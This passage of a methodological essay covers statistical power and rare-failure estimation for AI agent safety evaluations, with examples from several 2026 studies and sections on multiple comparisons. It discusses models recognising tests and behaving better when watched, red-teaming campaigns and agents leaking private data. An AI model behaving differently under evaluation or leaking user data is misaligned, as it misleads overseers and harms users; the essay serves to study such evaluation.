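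If neither arm produces a failure, the experiment gives no indication of which is safer. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a small model fine-tuned to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Neither the original model nor the fine-tuned one typically fails in 2,000 rollouts, which puts an upper bound of about 0.15% on both failure rates. It took a few hundred thousand rollouts to confirm that fine-tuning had made failures rarer.

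The bound also assumes that the rollouts are independent. Suppose the 50 rollouts consist of ten from each of five scenarios. The 5.8% bound still holds for the average rate on those five scenarios, but it can be far too low for new ones. If a tenth of all scenarios make the agent misbehave half the time and the rest never do, its overall rate of misbehaviour is 5%. Five randomly chosen scenarios include none of the dangerous ones 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and all 50 rollouts are then clean. With one rollout on each of 50 randomly chosen scenarios, the chance of a clean result would be only 8%.

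In the extreme case, each scenario triggers the behaviour either always or never. Nine of the ten rollouts per scenario then add no information, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45% of scenarios. For intermediate cases, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends a beta-binomial model, where each scenario has its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution. With a correlation of 0.5 between rollouts of the same scenario, this model gives a bound of 19%.

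If a model never misbehaved in the 875 rollouts of AM-Bench, the office-misconduct suite, its rate of misbehaviour on the suite's 35 scenarios would be below 0.34%. However, up to 8% of similar scenarios might still trigger the behaviour every time.

### Whether a clean benchmark can certify safety

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* turns these bounds into a general argument about certification. It compares two hypotheses: the harm rate is p, which is too high, or it is p/2, which is acceptable. A clean result has probability (1 − p)ⁿ under the first and (1 − p/2)ⁿ under the second, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by:

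((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))ⁿ ≈ e^(−np/2)

A clean result halves the odds if the benchmark has about 1.39/p prompts, where p is the harm rate. That is 138 prompts at a harm rate of 1%, 1,386 at 0.1% and 138,629 at 0.001%. The paper assumes that no feasible benchmark exceeds 100,000 prompts, so a clean result on a feasible benchmark cannot halve the odds when the harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000.

The stakes determine how much evidence to require. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The odds must then fall by a factor of 100, which takes 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1% and about 92,000 at 0.01%. Existing benchmarks provide useful evidence about common harms. At a rate of 1%, a clean run of AdvBench lowers the odds by a factor of about 14.

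The conclusion doesn't depend much on the choice of hypotheses. If the acceptable rate were zero instead of p/2, the required number of prompts would only halve. The limit of 100,000 matters more, and it is high for agents, since 100,000 rollouts at $4 each would cost $400,000. With 1,000 rollouts, the boundary rises to 0.14%, and it rises further if the prompts are related.

A benchmark run with no harmful behaviour also does not put an upper bound on the harm rate in use unless the test prompts represent real ones. The paper compared two harm benchmarks with ordinary user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This comparison leaves out deliberate attacks, which the benchmarks may represent better.

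The argument is weaker against other kinds of evaluation. Suppose a red-teaming campaign, in which testers adapt their prompts to the model's responses, succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure divides the odds by only 1.5. Testers therefore need to try the campaign on models known to be unsafe and on models known to be acceptable. They must also count the whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains.

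The paper states that its boundary would move if a method of adaptive elicitation needed resources that grew more slowly than 1/p as the rate of harm, p, fell. In related work, Reichherzer and colleagues estimated failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 with around 1,000 labelled rollouts by sampling from a deliberately less safe version of a model. The boundary therefore applies to clean results from a model's ordinary outputs, but not to every feasible evaluation.

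### Choosing scenarios in which the agent misbehaves

Researchers can raise the baseline rate by choosing scenarios that provoke the behaviour. Goel and Gurevych (2026) built 117 such scenarios for *Capable but Careless* to test whether agents that operate a user's apps disclose private information. A search program rewrote everyday requests, tried each version on three open models, and kept the versions in which the models usually completed the task and leaked something serious. The 15 agents in the main study leaked in 68% of scenarios on average, a rate high enough for a safeguard to produce a large drop.

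Goel and Gurevych give a minimum detectable effect (MDE) of 11.7 percentage points for 117 scenarios, but their calculation includes the sampling error of only one arm. For two unpaired arms, the MDE is 16 to 18 points, depending on whether the leak rate rises or falls.

A suite of scenarios selected because they provoke misbehaviour measures how often an agent misbehaves when provoked, not how often it misbehaves overall. Goel and Gurevych therefore use their rates to rank agents, not to estimate risk in deployment. As *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) puts it, "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability". A selected suite can also miss harm that an intervention causes in scenarios where the baseline agent behaves well, so researchers should include some unselected scenarios.

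Selecting scenarios because the baseline agent misbehaved in them on a few rollouts can also make an ineffective intervention look effective. Suppose the agent misbehaves half the time in 60 of 1,000 candidate scenarios and 1% of the time in the other 940, so its overall rate is about 4%. The researcher runs each scenario once and keeps those in which the agent misbehaved, about 30 of the 60 and 9 of the 940. The baseline's recorded rate on these 39 scenarios is 100%, but in a second run it would misbehave in only about 15 of them. An intervention that does nothing would therefore appear to prevent about 24 failures. This difference would be highly significant under McNemar's test, because all the discordant pairs favour the intervention.

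An extreme result is often partly luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next measurement, so the next result tends to be less extreme. This is called regression to the mean. *Implementation Science Workshop*, an article on primary care for the heaviest users of medical services, notes that these patients are likely to use less care the following year anyway. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that without an equivalent comparison group, it is easy to mistake such a fall for the effect of a programme.

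The remedy is to use the first rollouts only for choosing scenarios, then discard them and run fresh baseline rollouts alongside the intervention. In the example, the fresh baseline rate is 38%, and detecting a halving takes about 84 rollouts per arm instead of 1,140. Choosing the scenarios took 1,000 rollouts, nearly half the number saved on the first intervention, but later interventions can reuse the scenarios.

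Goel and Gurevych evaluated their agents in new rollouts, so selection did not inflate the agents' scores in this way. The models used in the search had leaked in 82% of their trials on the chosen scenarios, while agents from other model families leaked in 69%. Regression to the mean, differences between the models, or both could explain the gap.

### Earlier steps and degrees of harm

Many harmful outcomes take several steps. Suppose an agent opens a confidential file in 40% of rollouts and, in 10% of those, emails its contents to the wrong person, for an overall rate of 4%. The researcher could save the state of the environment just after the agent opens the file and start both arms from there. Detecting a halving, from 10% to 5%, would then take 432 rollouts per arm. However, this experiment would not measure whether the intervention makes the agent less likely to open the file. The researcher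 could instead count how often the agent opens the file, which has a higher baseline rate of 40%, but this would miss the effect of a safeguard that only blocks the email.

Skipping steps can also change how the agent behaves. In their main study, Goel and Gurevych gave agents the contents of the user's apps as text and asked only for the final action. When two of the agents had to use the apps themselves, the leak rate among runs that counted rose from 14% to 43% for one agent and from 55% to 80% for the other. Only 14 and 10 runs, respectively, got far enough to count, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

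The probability of a rare outcome can be estimated by breaking it into a chain of more likely intermediate events. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this approach to estimate how often models produce extremely long responses. Their method draws random prompts, keeps those with the longest responses, generates variations whose responses are at least as long, and repeats the process with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the prompts at each stage pass the next threshold, the probability of passing three thresholds is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000.

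The method needs only prompts and responses, and as few as 200 evaluations. But the probability applies to artificial prompts built from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating it as a rate in deployment.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea within a response. The method uses the model's internal signals to find partial outputs that seem likely to end in the rare event, and devotes more of the sampling budget to continuing them. All the text still comes from the original model, so the method still estimates the probability of the original event.

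With a graded score, every rollout provides information, including those without an outright failure. Suppose a judge's severity scores follow a normal distribution, and the 4% of rollouts above a cut-off count as harmful. Lowering every score by 0.303 standard deviations halves that share. Detecting the shift in the average score takes 2 × 7.85/0.303², or about 170 rollouts per arm, compared with 1,140 to detect the halving from pass/fail outcomes.

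But average severity differs from the rate of serious harm. A safeguard could lower the average by reducing only minor lapses, or prevent the worst failures while barely changing the average, so researchers should report both measures. Severity ratings may also be less reliable than yes-or-no verdicts. Goel and Gurevych's two scoring methods agreed 98% of the time on whether an output contained a leak, but gave different severity ratings 58% of the time, partly because one method rated every leak 4 or 5 out of 5.

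### Estimating rare failures from frequent ones

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always chose its most probable next token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 responses per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

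Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate such small probabilities with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more frequent, then sample from the altered model. They weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The average of these weights, with harmless responses counted as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the original model's rate of harmful responses. This method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

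The method still measures the same quantity, but it requires the probability of every token. Each long agentic rollout's weight is a product of thousands of ratios, so a few rollouts could dominate the average.

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend the original model's token probabilities with those of a less safe variant. They measure the failure rate at blends where failures are common, then extrapolate to the original model, assuming the logarithm of the rate follows a straight line. The method matched direct sampling at identifying which harmful requests a small model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts, using up to 30 times fewer rollouts.

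The trend is misleading if the two models fail in different ways. A comment on their article gives an example in which the less safe variant often calls users a "numbskull", while the original model's rare insult is usually "buffoon". Blending in the variant makes only "numbskull" more frequent, so the extrapolation would give an insult rate of 1 in 1,000,000 for the original model when the true rate is above 1 in 100,000.

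Reichherzer and colleagues use extrapolation to estimate a model's failure rates before and after fine-tuning. They reverse the change that fine-tuning made to the model's token probabilities and continue past the original model until failures are common. In their main example, 124 of 1,024 rollouts failed at that point. They use the token probabilities in those failures to calculate how quickly the failure rate is changing there, then extend a straight line on a logarithmic scale to estimate the rates for the original and fine-tuned models. Across 41 tests, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling.

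An error of a factor of three is too large to establish that a failure rate has halved. The ratio between the two models' rates also comes from the slope of a straight line fitted where failures are common, so the effect of fine-tuning on rare failures is assumed rather than measured. Reichherzer and colleagues tested the method on short pieces of code, and it may work less well for long agentic rollouts.

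All three methods estimate how often a model fails on given prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead forecast how likely the worst prompt in a large deployment is to elicit the behaviour. They calculate this probability for each test prompt, fit a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale, and extend the line to larger numbers of prompts. In their tests of dangerous requests, they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, and the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. An intervention could lower the worst prompt's probability without changing the average rate, or lower only the average.

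The forecast assumes that the test prompts include the kinds that cause the worst failures in deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can be far too low when a dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the highest probability of an offensive opening word for all eleven models tested.

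### When the agent recognizes a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, points out that safety benchmarks usually assume this does not happen.

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 4% of rollouts when it believes a task is real and in 0.5% when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes the test in 80% of rollouts. Its measured rate is 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 0.5%, or 1.2%. More rollouts make this estimate more precise but don't move it closer to the 4% rate on tasks the agent believes are real.

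The same bias can distort a comparison. If a new safety prompt only makes tests easier to recognize, so that the agent recognizes 95% of them, the measured rate falls from 1.2% to about 0.7%. The prompt appears to prevent over 40% of the harm, but the agent behaves the same on real tasks. Conversely, an intervention that halves misbehaviour on tasks the agent believes are real, and changes nothing else, lowers the measured rate only from 1.2% to 0.8%. Pairing and fresh baseline rollouts don't correct either error.

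More realistic tests can reduce the bias. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations from an earlier model's deployment, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next response. This also makes the prompts more representative, but very rare behaviour still requires many samples. Researchers can also compare how often the transcripts in each arm mention a possible test. A large difference is a warning sign, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

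## How large real intervention effects are, and which suites can detect them

In studies from 2026, the effects of changes to AI agents range from zero to more than 80 percentage points. A suite of 50 tasks can detect some of these effects but is far too small to detect others.

### Effects in six studies

Three of the studies concern safety. Goel and Gurevych added privacy instructions to the prompts of agents that leaked personal information, and Siu and colleagues gave the agents in SUDOBENCH a list of permissions. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) made one agent in a team responsible for safety.

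The others concern capability. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a code-search tool and several sets of skills, which are files of written advice an agent can consult. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested expert-written skills on operations research, the use of mathematical optimization to plan things such as delivery routes and hospital schedules. Yang and colleagues gave coding agents feedback after failed attempts at web development.

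The table gives effects and minimum detectable effects (MDEs) in percentage points. For leaks, a negative effect is an improvement. Most of the intervals and MDEs are approximations based on the studies' published rates, counts and standard deviations. The intervals and MDEs for Hu and colleagues apply only to the tasks tested.

| Study | Intervention and model | Tasks × rollouts per arm | Baseline | Effect (95% interval) | MDE |
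|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and Gurevych | Privacy prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 117 × 1 | 92% leak | −63 (−73 to −53) | 13 |
| Goel and Gurevych | Privacy prompt, GPT-5.4 | 117 × 1 | 38% leak | −27 (−41 to −13) | 20 |
| Goel and Gurevych | Privacy prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 | 117 × 1 | 16% leak | −8 (−17 to +1) | 12 |
| Siu and colleagues | List of permissions, ten models | 45 × 1 | 5% pass | +47 on average | 27 per model, with 20 discordant scenarios |
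| Srinivasan and colleagues | Safety lead, sepsis task, five models | 1 × about 30 | 16% or less for Mythos Preview | −1 to +79 by model (each ±14) | 20 per model |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Safety lead, news task, five models | 1 × about 30 | 75% on average | −6 to +7 by model (each ±9) | 13 per model |
| Hu and colleagues | Code-search tool, Qwen-3.5 Plus | 200 × 3 | 67% pass | +5.3 (+0.6 to +10.0) | 6.7 |
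| Hu and colleagues | Researchers' skills, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 200 × 1 (baseline × 3) | 72.5% pass | +0.5 (−2.5 to +3.5) | 4.3 |
| Hu and colleagues | Researchers' skills, MiniMax-M3 | 100 × 1 (baseline × 3) | 60% pass | +2.0 (−7 to +11) | 12.9 |
| Li and colleagues | Expert skills, GPT-5.4 | 107 × 1 | 39% pass | −3.7 (−12 to +4) | 12 |
| Yang and colleagues | Feedback, MiniMax M2.7 | 50 projects × 1 | 27% pass | +1.5 (−8 to +11) | 10 to 13 |
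| Yang and colleagues | Feedback, GLM-5 | 50 projects × 1 | 44.5% pass | −6.8 (−16 to +3) | 10 to 13 |

Yang and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 24 points per project. The minimum detectable effect is 10 points if that is the standard deviation of the difference between two runs, and 13 points if it is the standard deviation of the score from one run. The intervals in the table are based on the second interpretation.

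Evidence on repository instruction files is weaker still. Khatri's study of 17 tasks has an MDE above 30 points.

### Privacy prompts for agents that leak

Goel and Gurevych tried three additions to the system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before its task. The first was an instruction to read only the fields the task required. The second was a set of four principles for sharing information. The third, which is the one used in the table, required the agent to name the recipient and consider what was appropriate for that person before writing anything. Three models ran each version once on all 117 scenarios.

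Across the three models, the share of attempted scenarios with a leak fell from 51.7% to between 15.8% and 19.0%. The agents weren't avoiding leaks by refusing to work, since they completed 79% to 86% of the tasks with a privacy prompt, up from 63% without one. A separate model that redacted the agents' finished messages reduced leaks slightly further but cut task completion to 23%.

The paper's MDE of 11.7 points for 117 scenarios leaves out one arm's sampling error, as does its figure of 17.2 points for 50. Both figures come from Cohen's h, a measure of effect size:

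h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

On this scale, the standard error of a proportion is close to 1/√n whatever the proportion is. The difference between two independent arms therefore has a standard error of √(2/n), not the 1/√n that Goel and Gurevych used. With this correction, the smallest detectable fall from the 65% leak rate implied by their figures is 18 points with 117 scenarios and 28 points with 50. A paired analysis of the individual scenarios would lower these thresholds.

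The average fall of 33 to 36 points is large enough that this correction doesn't matter. It matters more for Claude Opus 4.7, which had a baseline leak rate of only 16% of attempted scenarios. This design can reliably detect a prompt's effect on that model only if the prompt prevents at least about 70% of the leaks. The recipient prompt prevented about half, and the interval for the change in leak rate runs from a rise of 1 point to a fall of 17.

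The experiment also can't rank the three prompts. Their average leak rates differ by at most 3.2 points, while the MDE between two of them would be at least 7 points even if all 351 results per prompt were independent. But the 117 scenarios are variations on 28 hand-written ones. If the prompt's effects on variations of the same original were correlated at 0.2, the MDE for one model would rise from 18 points to about 23.

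A power calculation should also count only the rollouts that produce a usable result. Goel and Gurevych report at least 99.7% power for their tests in live apps, based on 50 scenarios per agent. Most of those runs ended before the agent had sent anything, so the leak rates come from 14 runs for one agent and 10 for the other. With so few runs, the power to detect shifts of the size they observed would be about 65% for the first agent and 39% for the second.

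### Small changes in success, large changes in cost

Hu and colleagues wanted to make coding agents cheaper without making them less successful. They had found that agents often reread code, rewrote nearly identical scripts and reran tests without having changed anything. This repetition accounted for 7% to 23% of a task's cost, depending on the agent.

They tested three remedies. The first was CodeGraph, a search tool that finds code by its structure. The second was a set of skills written by an AI agent that had analyzed earlier rollouts. The third was a set of skills written by the researchers, who condensed their findings into seven general principles. Four combinations of model and scaffold attempted 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 100 from a related suite, SWE-bench Pro.

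Running every arm three times would have cost about $7,500. Hu and colleagues instead ran all eight baselines and nine of the 24 intervention arms three times, and the other 15 once. They used the standard deviation of each baseline's pass rate over its three runs as a "noise floor" for judging the interventions. These floors ranged from 0.87 to 4.00 points.

If the noise floor is s, the difference between one intervention run and the average of three baseline runs has a standard error of s√(1 + 1/3), or 1.15s. Hu and colleagues call a change robust if it is at least 1.645 standard errors (1.90s) from zero, which is a one-sided test at the 5% level. For 80% power in a two-sided test, the true change must be 2.8 standard errors (3.23s). The minimum detectable effect of a single run therefore ranges from 2.8 points at the lowest noise floor to 12.9 at the highest.

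Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because three runs give only a rough estimate of s, with a relative standard error of about 52% by the paper's calculation. A t-test that allowed for this would raise the threshold for a single run from 1.90s to 3.37s.

Averaging the variances across the four combinations gives a steadier estimate of about 2.4 points for the 200 tasks and 3.2 for the 100. Rescaling the median in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* to these suite sizes gives 2.4 and 3.4. A claim about new tasks must also allow for how much the effect varies from task to task. If it varies as much as in the 50-task example, the MDE for a single run is about 8 points on 200 tasks and 11 on 100.

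Most changes in pass rate were within 3.5 points of zero, but the changes in cost were much larger. With the researchers' skills, the cost per task fell by 41.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a simple scaffold. Its baseline cost varied by only 5.4% between runs, so a single run had an MDE of about 17%. The rollouts were therefore enough to establish a large saving, but the change in pass rate was still uncertain by 3 points in either direction, even on those 200 tasks.

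### Thirty runs of one task

Srinivasan and colleagues studied agents that had to balance two conflicting goals. In the sepsis task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety score was the share of sepsis patients the program caught, but treating more patients raised costs. In the news task, the program recommended 50 articles. The safety score was the share that were not misinformation, but misinformation attracted more readers.

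In the baseline team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, and nobody was responsible for the safety of the finished program. The intervention was an instruction to the manager to appoint one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file. Another arm had both the safety lead and a written safety specification for the whole team. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arm about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

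| Model | Lead, sepsis | Lead and document, sepsis | Lead, news | Lead and document, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +78.9 | +84.2 | +4.9 | +3.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | +37.6 | +36.1 | +7.0 | +4.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | +23.1 | +29.0 | +7.0 | +15.3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +15.9 | +19.1 | −0.2 | +11.7 |
| Opus 4.1 | −0.6 | +10.9 | −5.6 | +10.4 |

Safety scores on the sepsis task had a standard deviation of about 27 points between runs. With 30 runs per arm, the standard error of the difference is 27 × √(2/30), or 7 points, and the minimum detectable effect (MDE) for one model is about 20 points. On the news task, the standard deviation was 18 points and the MDE is about 13.

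The lead had its largest effect where the team had the most room to improve. The baseline team of Mythos Preview agents scored 59 points below a single agent on the sepsis task. The lead and document together raised the team's score by 84 points, so its baseline can't have been above 16%. The Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1 teams scored within about 5 points of a single agent, and the lead changed their scores much less.

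Across all the runs, the lead raised the sepsis score by a significant 26.4 points and the news score by 1.5, which was not significant. These averages describe only the five models tested, and generalizing to other models means counting each model as one observation. The five sepsis effects average 31 points but vary so much that the 95% interval runs from −6 to 68. The combined intervention's effect on the news task averaged only 9 points, but it is easier to establish because all five effects were positive and fairly similar, giving an interval from 3 to 15.

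The experiment is much weaker evidence about other tasks. Thirty runs of one task show how the intervention works on that task, but two tasks are too few to estimate how much the effect varies between tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested an independent ethics lead on ten consulting assignments. For Opus 4.1, adding the lead raised the ethics ratings that a language model gave the team, but most other models had smaller gaps between team and single agent to begin with.

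### Which effects 50 to 100 tasks can detect

The largest effects in these studies came from correcting a specific, frequent failure. DeepSeek V4 Pro leaked almost every time until its prompt made it consider the recipient. The SUDOBENCH agents rarely passed a scenario until they had a list of permissions. A tool that makes impossible tasks possible should have a similarly large effect.

General help for an agent that already does reasonably well has changed pass rates much less. The skills, code search and feedback in the first table changed pass rates by less than 7 points. Differences in computing resources can have as large an effect, as Anthropic's 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench showed.

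With the variances of the 50-task example, one run of 50 tasks detects a 30-point effect about 95% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect takes about ten rollouts per task on 50 tasks, or five per task on 100, and 50 tasks are slightly too few to detect a 5-point effect. Choosing between two good interventions can also require this precision, because the difference between them is usually smaller than the effect of either.

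When the failure is rare, however, even a perfect safeguard has too small an effect for a suite of this size.

### Choosing the effect to plan for

Teams often take the expected effect for a power calculation from earlier studies. An average of published effects is a poor guide, partly because power does not rise in proportion to the effect. On the sepsis task, a design with 30 runs per arm has 99% power to detect the five models' average effect of 31 points. For the models' individual effects, its power averages about 72%, ranging from nearly 100% for Mythos Preview to 5% for Opus 4.1.

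Published effects also come from conditions that make them larger. Goel and Gurevych used scenarios that a search program had selected for provoking leaks, so there were far more leaks to prevent than in ordinary use. Researchers are also more likely to publish statistically significant effects, and in small experiments those estimates tend to be too large.

A better target is the smallest effect that would change a decision. CodeGraph raised the cost of MiniMax-M3 on SWE-bench Verified from about $0.46 to $0.59 per task. If an additional solved task is worth $5 to a team, the extra $0.13 pays for itself when the success rate rises by at least 0.13/5, or 2.6 points. At MiniMax-M3's noise floor of 3.33 points, detecting that rise on the same 200 tasks would take 26 runs per arm and cost about $5,500. If an additional solved task is worth only $1, the success rate has to rise by 13 points,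 which one or two runs per arm are enough to detect.

Hu and colleagues measured a gain of 0.3 points in a single run, with an interval from roughly −7 to +8. That result is enough to reject the tool at $1 per solved task, but not to decide at $5. The average effect of code-search tools in other papers would not help with either decision.

The same reasoning applies to safeguards, although their benefits are harder to put a value on. A team can ask how many leaks a safeguard would have to prevent to justify the delays and refusals it causes. When a change has no known drawback, such as a clearer sentence in a prompt, almost any improvement would justify it, so the experiment mainly needs to rule out serious harm.

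If a team lacks the budget to detect its target effect, it can look for a less noisy outcome measure or decide in advance to use the experiment only to screen for large effects.

### When a small suite is enough

Screening is a reasonable use of a small suite. Suppose a team has ten candidate prompts, of which one raises the success rate by 30 points and nine do nothing. Running each prompt and a shared baseline once on 50 tasks takes 550 rollouts. The team has about a 95% chance of detecting the good prompt, and on average only 0.2 of the useless ones will look significantly better than the baseline. It can then retest the apparent winners with fresh rollouts. But if the good prompt adds only 5 points, the screen will miss it about nine times in ten.

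Reading the rollouts can also provide evidence that is missing from the pass rate. In an early version of Yang and colleagues' system, a language model interpreted what a browser displayed and reported to the coding agent. On a project to build a calculator, the model reported a page title and server errors that didn't exist, and the agent passed 4 of the 20 tasks instead of 11. Results on a single project vary so much that the drop alone would prove little, but the false reports were visible in the logs, and the researchers removed the interpretation step.

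Agent logs also show why costs were higher with CodeGraph. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Code normally delegated some of its searching to a cheaper model, making about five calls per task. With CodeGraph, the expensive model did all the work. Claude Code made no calls to the cheaper model on any of the 200 tasks, a change so complete that it doesn't need a significance test.

Reading transcripts can also show whether the agent used the intervention. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 had nine expert skills, but it opened only the general workflow guide on 71 of the 107 tasks and a specialized skill on 35. If the specialized skills had raised the success rate by 15 points wherever the agent opened them, the gain over the whole suite would have been about 5 points. On one task, the agent's plan passed all 516 checks the agent had written but broke a limit on chicken production,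 because both the plan and the checking program left out that limit. A developer who reads that transcript knows to ask for independent checks.

Someone who compares rollouts knowing which ones passed can find a reason for almost any difference. GPT-5.4 passed eight tasks only with the expert skills and twelve only without them, a difference well within chance (p = 0.50 by McNemar's exact test). The paper's summary table implies an even smaller loss, of less than 1 point. Li and colleagues compared the rollouts on these 20 tasks and concluded that skills help when they lead the agent to do more diagnosis and searching. They also ran another agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro, three times under identical conditions. It passed 33 tasks in some runs but failed them in others, so two identical runs would disagree on about 22 tasks on average. Many of the gains and losses they attributed to the skills may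 therefore have been due to chance.

Srinivasan and colleagues read their rollouts more systematically. They used a language model to record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed a harm to patients and tried to fix it, and they required a quotation to support each finding. Differences in these behaviours accounted for 76% of the safety lead's effect on the sepsis task. They caution that this share is not a causal estimate, because they assigned the lead at random but not the testing or fixing. The language model's input also included each run's final score, which could have influenced its judgments. Hiding the score and the arm from whoever reads the rollouts, and including a random sample from both arms, would strengthen this kind of evidence.

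## Multiple comparisons, early stopping and exaggerated effects

The power calculations so far assume one comparison, planned in advance and tested once. But teams usually make many comparisons, look at results as they come in and report the ones that stand out. These habits raise the false positive rate above 5% and exaggerate the reported effects.

### How false positives accumulate

At a significance threshold of 0.05, a test of an intervention with no effect gives a false positive 5% of the time. Across 20 independent tests of such interventions, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

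An agent study can easily reach 20 tests. Trying two new prompts on five models makes ten comparisons, and recording both success and cost makes 20. Dividing the tasks into three categories makes 60. If a judge rates harm from 1 to 5, the team can also set the threshold for a harmful rollout at 3, 4 or 5, and each threshold gives another version of the test. Siu and colleagues made 90 comparisons on a single score in SUDOBENCH.

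Such tests are rarely independent. When a team compares ten prompts that have no effect with one shared baseline, an unlucky baseline run makes all ten look good. The chance of at least one false positive is then about 29%, compared with 40% if each prompt has its own baseline. The expected number of false positives is 0.5 in both cases, but with a shared baseline they tend to occur together.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

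Suppose a team tests six prompts and gets the p-values in the table below. Each result except the last would be significant if it were the only test. The table also gives the threshold for each p-value under three common corrections, with an asterisk where the result is significant.

| Prompt | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.0083* | 0.0083* | 0.0083* |
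| B | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100* | 0.0167* |
| C | 0.019 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250* |
| D | 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333* |
| E | 0.046 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| F | 0.380 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

**Bonferroni** divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so only prompt A is significant.

**Holm** compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The threshold can relax after prompt A passes because, if A works, only five prompts remain that could give a false positive. If A doesn't work, the false positive has already happened, and the first threshold keeps the chance of that low.

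The Holm and Bonferroni methods both limit the chance of one or more false positives in the whole set of tests (the family-wise error rate) to 5%, however the tests are correlated. Holm always gives at least as many significant results as Bonferroni, but Bonferroni is still useful for planning and for confidence intervals, which it widens by a fixed factor.

**Benjamini–Hochberg** ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a threshold of 0.05 times its rank, divided by the number of tests. It finds the largest p-value at or below its threshold, then declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. Prompt C would therefore be significant even with a p-value of 0.026, because D meets its threshold. The method keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results, at or below 5% when the tests are independent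 or have common kinds of positive correlation.

Holm suits a decision in which a single false positive would have serious consequences, for example when a team will deploy any safeguard that passes. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a screen of many candidates that the team will retest. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a guide for engineering and computer science students, recommends Benjamini–Hochberg as the default for reporting which of many tests are significant.

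The more clear effects there are, the more lenient the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold becomes for doubtful ones. In SUDOBENCH, where 63 of the 90 results were significant without correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for the 63rd smallest p-value is 0.035, while the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0006 for every result. The smallest of the significant gains (p = 0.039) would not be significant under either correction.

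### What correction costs

A Bonferroni correction for ten tests lowers the significance level to 0.5% and raises z_sig in the sample-size formula from 1.96 to 2.81. The required sample size rises by a factor of (2.81 + 0.84)²/(1.96 + 0.84)², or 1.70. In the 50-task example with ten rollouts per task, the minimum detectable effect (MDE) rises from 8.9 points to 11.5, and power to detect an 8.9-point effect falls from 80% to 50%. Restoring 80% power would take 85 tasks with ten rollouts each, or 26 rollouts per task on the same 50 tasks.

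With a single run of 50 tasks, significance on McNemar's exact test would require at least nine discordant pairs, all in the same direction, instead of six. The smallest gain that could be significant would rise from 12 percentage points to 18.

The sample size required under a Bonferroni correction grows slowly with the number of tests. Kotawala calculated that correcting for 40 comparisons of language models multiplies the required number of questions by 2.11. The correction can be stricter than necessary when comparisons share the same tasks, as Arawjo warns, but a less strict method sometimes improves sensitivity only slightly. For ten prompts and one shared baseline, Dunnett's test, which accounts for the shared baseline, would lower the MDE only from 11.5 points to 11.3.

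### Ways to lose less power

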